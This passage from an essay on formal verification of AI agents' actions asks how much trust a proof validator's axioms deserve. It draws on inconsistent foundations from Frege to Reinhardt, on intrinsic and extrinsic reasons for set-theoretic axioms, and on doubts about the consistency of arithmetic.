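When good checkers agree, designers have reason to believe that V proves the claim, but they learn nothing about whether V's axioms are true or even consistent. Likewise, a bug in a checker doesn't cast doubt on the axioms. Fixing the code was enough to remove the bugs of 2026, none of which was in Lean's axioms. An inconsistent axiom would have to be replaced, along with every proof that depended on it.

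### Foundations that turned out to be inconsistent

Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* in 1893, aiming to derive arithmetic from logic alone. One axiom, Basic Law V, gives every concept an extension, roughly the class of things that fall under it, and makes two extensions equal exactly when the same things fall under both concepts. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. Basic Law V implies that this class exists, but it would be a member of itself exactly if it weren't, so the law leads to a contradiction. Frege's second volume was already in press, and he added an afterword with a weaker version of the law. Later logicians showed that the weaker version also leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects.

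W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* came out in 1940, when everyone in the field knew about Russell's paradox. Two years later, J. Barkley Rosser derived a different paradox from its axioms, one involving the collection of all ordinals. Hao Wang found a repair, which Quine adopted in 1951. Wang also proved that the repaired system is consistent if New Foundations, an older system of Quine's, is consistent.

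New Foundations had no accepted consistency proof until Randall Holmes produced one that Sky Wilshaw checked in Lean in 2024. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* asked how strong a theory Holmes's proof needs. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but only those that count as axioms in type theory, so it would list none for a constructive proof of Con(PA). Counting the universes (Lean's levels of types) in the proof would give an upper limit, but the contributor expected that limit to be something like ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, far above Holmes's own estimate. The chain of certifiers from Quine's repaired system through New Foundations to Lean therefore ends in a theory that may be much stronger than necessary.

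In 1971 Per Martin-Löf circulated a theory of types that included a type of all types, which was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. Martin-Löf's manuscript also contained a proof that every calculation in the theory ends, which would have implied that the theory was consistent. But the proof relied on principles as strong as the theory's own, so the contradiction undermined it too. Lean and similar systems avoid Girard's paradox with an endless series of universes, each of which is a member of the next.

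William Reinhardt proposed an especially strong large cardinal axiom in the late 1960s. It states that some map from the universe of sets into itself preserves every statement about sets but moves at least one set. Kenneth Kunen refuted it in 1971 using the axiom of choice. Whether it is consistent without choice remains open.

Kunen's result also shows that a relative certificate for adding an axiom to one theory doesn't necessarily hold for a stronger theory. Gödel proved that adding the axiom of choice to ZF can't create a contradiction, but adding it to ZF with Reinhardt's axiom does. Gödel's proof doesn't carry over because it considers only the sets in L, where Reinhardt's axiom fails.

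Adding axioms to V can create a contradiction but never remove one, so a stronger V is never less likely to be inconsistent. Anyone who doubts PA+1 has to doubt something about arithmetic itself, but a validator that uses all of Lean's logic also relies on inaccessible cardinals. Making V much stronger than the agent needs exposes every approval to errors in axioms that most approvals never use.

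### Axioms that seem true in themselves

Philosophers distinguish between intrinsic reasons for an axiom, which come from understanding the concepts in it, and extrinsic reasons, which come from its consequences. Kurt Gödel described both in an essay on the continuum problem that he published in 1947 and expanded in 1964. He thought the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true".

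The usual intrinsic argument for ZFC is that sets form in stages, each set from members that appeared at earlier stages. This picture explains why there is no set of all sets that are not members of themselves. No set in it is a member of itself, so that collection would contain every set, and there is no stage by which all the sets have appeared. The picture also supports most of the axioms. For example, if two sets have appeared by some stage, a set containing just those two can appear at the next one. George Boolos argued in 1971 that the picture doesn't support the axiom of replacement, which ensures that the stages go on long enough. Designers who agree with him can still accept the set theory behind Candle's logic, because the hypothesis Kumar and colleagues use doesn't include replacement.

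The strongest axioms that set theorists study go well beyond what intrinsic reasons can support. A natural way to extend the picture is to say that the universe of sets is too rich for any statement to single it out, so whatever is true of the whole universe is already true at some stage. In 2009, Peter Koellner, a philosopher and logician at Harvard, examined strengthened versions of this idea and found that each was either fairly weak by the standards of large cardinals or inconsistent.

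An intrinsic argument, if right, establishes soundness and so covers every kind of claim the validator approves. But people can be wrong about what seems evident. For example, a type of all types seemed natural to an outstanding logician. Frege's case is more encouraging, since he wrote in his afterword that Basic Law V had never seemed as evident to him as his other axioms. Designers could likewise record which of the validator's axioms they find less evident than the rest, then check whether a given approval uses any of them.

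PA does well by this standard, because its axioms describe counting and most people who understand them can't see how one of them could be false. The claim that inaccessible cardinals exist does less well, but many set theorists accept it for other reasons.

### Axioms that have fruitful consequences

Gödel thought that people could also accept an axiom for the kind of reasons they accept a physical theory. It might have so many verifiable consequences, and clarify a subject so much, that they would have good reason to accept it even if it didn't seem evident.

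One reason to believe large cardinal axioms is that some of their consequences were later proved from much weaker axioms. An example involves infinite games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers. One player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a certain set, and the other wins if it doesn't. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that for a broad class of these sets, one of the players always has a winning strategy. In 1975 he proved this from ZFC alone for a large part of that class, the Borel sets. Koellner and others also point out that stronger large cardinal axioms systematically settle many old questions about sets of real numbers.

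Penelope Maddy, a philosopher of mathematics, showed in two 1988 papers that set theorists often argue for axioms in this way. In a 2011 book she went further and suggested that intrinsic reasons are valuable only because they tend to lead to good mathematics. Her view fits the practice of set theorists well, but it is less reassuring for designers, who need the validator to be right about programs. An axiom could lead to good mathematics and still imply that some program halts when it doesn't.

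Frege's system shows another weakness of this kind of evidence. The system was fruitful, since Frege derived the basic laws of arithmetic from it. Logicians later noticed that he needed Basic Law V only to prove that two concepts apply to equally many things exactly when those things can be paired off one to one. Arithmetic follows from that principle without Law V, and the principle is consistent if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is. The system's success was therefore evidence for the principle but not for the stronger law from which Frege had derived it. Martin's confirmed prediction is likewise evidence for large cardinals only to the extent that nothing weaker explains it, and ZFC, which is weaker, does explain it.

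How strongly a confirmed consequence supports V depends on its form. If V proves a Π1 claim and people later prove it by safer means, they have learned only that V meets a condition that every consistent theory meets. A confirmed halting claim is better evidence. If V proves that a thousand different programs halt, and all of them do, there is some reason to think that V's halting claims are true in general, although people can check only programs that halt quickly. Anyone who wants to conclude from V's successes that it is sound must, like Gödel, treat success as a sign of truth.

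### Long use without a contradiction

Mathematicians have used the axioms of PA since the late 1880s and those of ZFC, in roughly their present form, since the 1920s, and nobody has found a contradiction in either. Contradictions were found in Frege's system after nine years, in Quine's after two, and in Martin-Löf's and Reinhardt's within a few years, though far fewer people were working with these systems. The contradictions had short proofs, and specialists found them soon after they began to study the systems seriously.

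This record is good evidence that PA and ZFC have no short contradiction, and weaker evidence that they have none at all. It can support only consistency. If PA is consistent, people could use PA with ¬Con(PA) added for a thousand years without deriving a contradiction, even though that theory proves that some programs halt when they don't. A designer whose only reason to trust V is its record can therefore rely on V's proofs of Π1 claims, but not on its proofs that programs halt. The default entitlement that Horsten describes also covers only consistency.

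Comparing theories gives slightly more reason to believe the validator's axioms. The theories that mathematicians arrive at naturally seem to fall into a single order of strength, and any two of them agree on every arithmetical question that both settle. If some of them were wrong about which programs halt, we would expect others to contradict them somewhere. But theories that share a mistaken assumption would also agree, and most of these grew out of the same few ideas about numbers and sets.

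### Doubts about arithmetic itself

Some mathematicians have doubted even PA. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, argued in a 2010 lecture that people should take seriously the possibility that arithmetic is inconsistent. Gentzen's proof didn't reassure him, because he saw no better reason to believe in induction up to ε0 than in the consistency of PA. He suggested that mathematics could go on even if its foundations were inconsistent. Mathematicians would construct a proof by any means, then run a procedure to test whether that particular proof is reliable.

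In type theory, a procedure might simplify a proof that a certain number exists until the number appears. A validator could do this for some of its approvals. If a proof that a program halts yields the number of steps, the designers can run the program for that many steps to see whether it halts. They can't do this for a proof that a program never deletes its log, because that proof gives no number of steps to run.

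Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, had a more specific objection. The induction axioms of PA apply to formulas that quantify over all numbers, and he thought this treats the numbers as a finished collection before induction has defined them. In a 1986 book, he developed a weaker arithmetic that avoids this. He didn't accept that 2ⁿ exists for every number n, and his arithmetic can't prove it. In September 2011, he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk each found an error in it, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days.

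The episode is mild evidence that PA is consistent, since an expert had spent years looking for a contradiction without finding one. It doesn't answer Nelson's objection, which is about whether we have reason to believe the axioms. But someone who shares his doubts should also object to the agent. If PA is inconsistent, an agent that reasons in PA can prove any action acceptable, even before anyone gives it a validator.
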